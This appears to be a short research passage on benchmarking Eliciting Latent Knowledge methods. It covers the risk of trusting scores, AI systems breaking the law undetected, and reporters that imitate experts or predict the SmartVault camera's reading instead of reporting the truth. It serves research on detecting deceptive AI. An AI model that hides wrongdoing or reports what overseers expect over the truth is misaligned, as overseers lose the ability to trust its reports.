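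A benchmark for ELK would still help with the parts that people can check, but developers might trust a method because of its score and then apply it where the score is weak evidence that it works. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to catch AI systems breaking the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could test the method on real cases of this, so its failures might stay hidden until one was catastrophic.

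Testing a method on harder questions, which experts can answer and ordinary labellers can't, doesn't fully solve this, because a reporter that imitates the experts will pass. Secrets that researchers implant in a model are a better test, because a reporter that only repeats what an ordinary user would believe can't find them. But the researchers know the secrets they implanted, so this still doesn't test whether a method can elicit facts that no human knows.

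The other option is to ask about something that a future measurement will settle. This allows tests on facts that nobody knows yet. But a reporter could then succeed by predicting the measurement instead of reporting the fact. In the SmartVault, that reporter would report the diamond as safe whenever it predicted that the camera would show a diamond.
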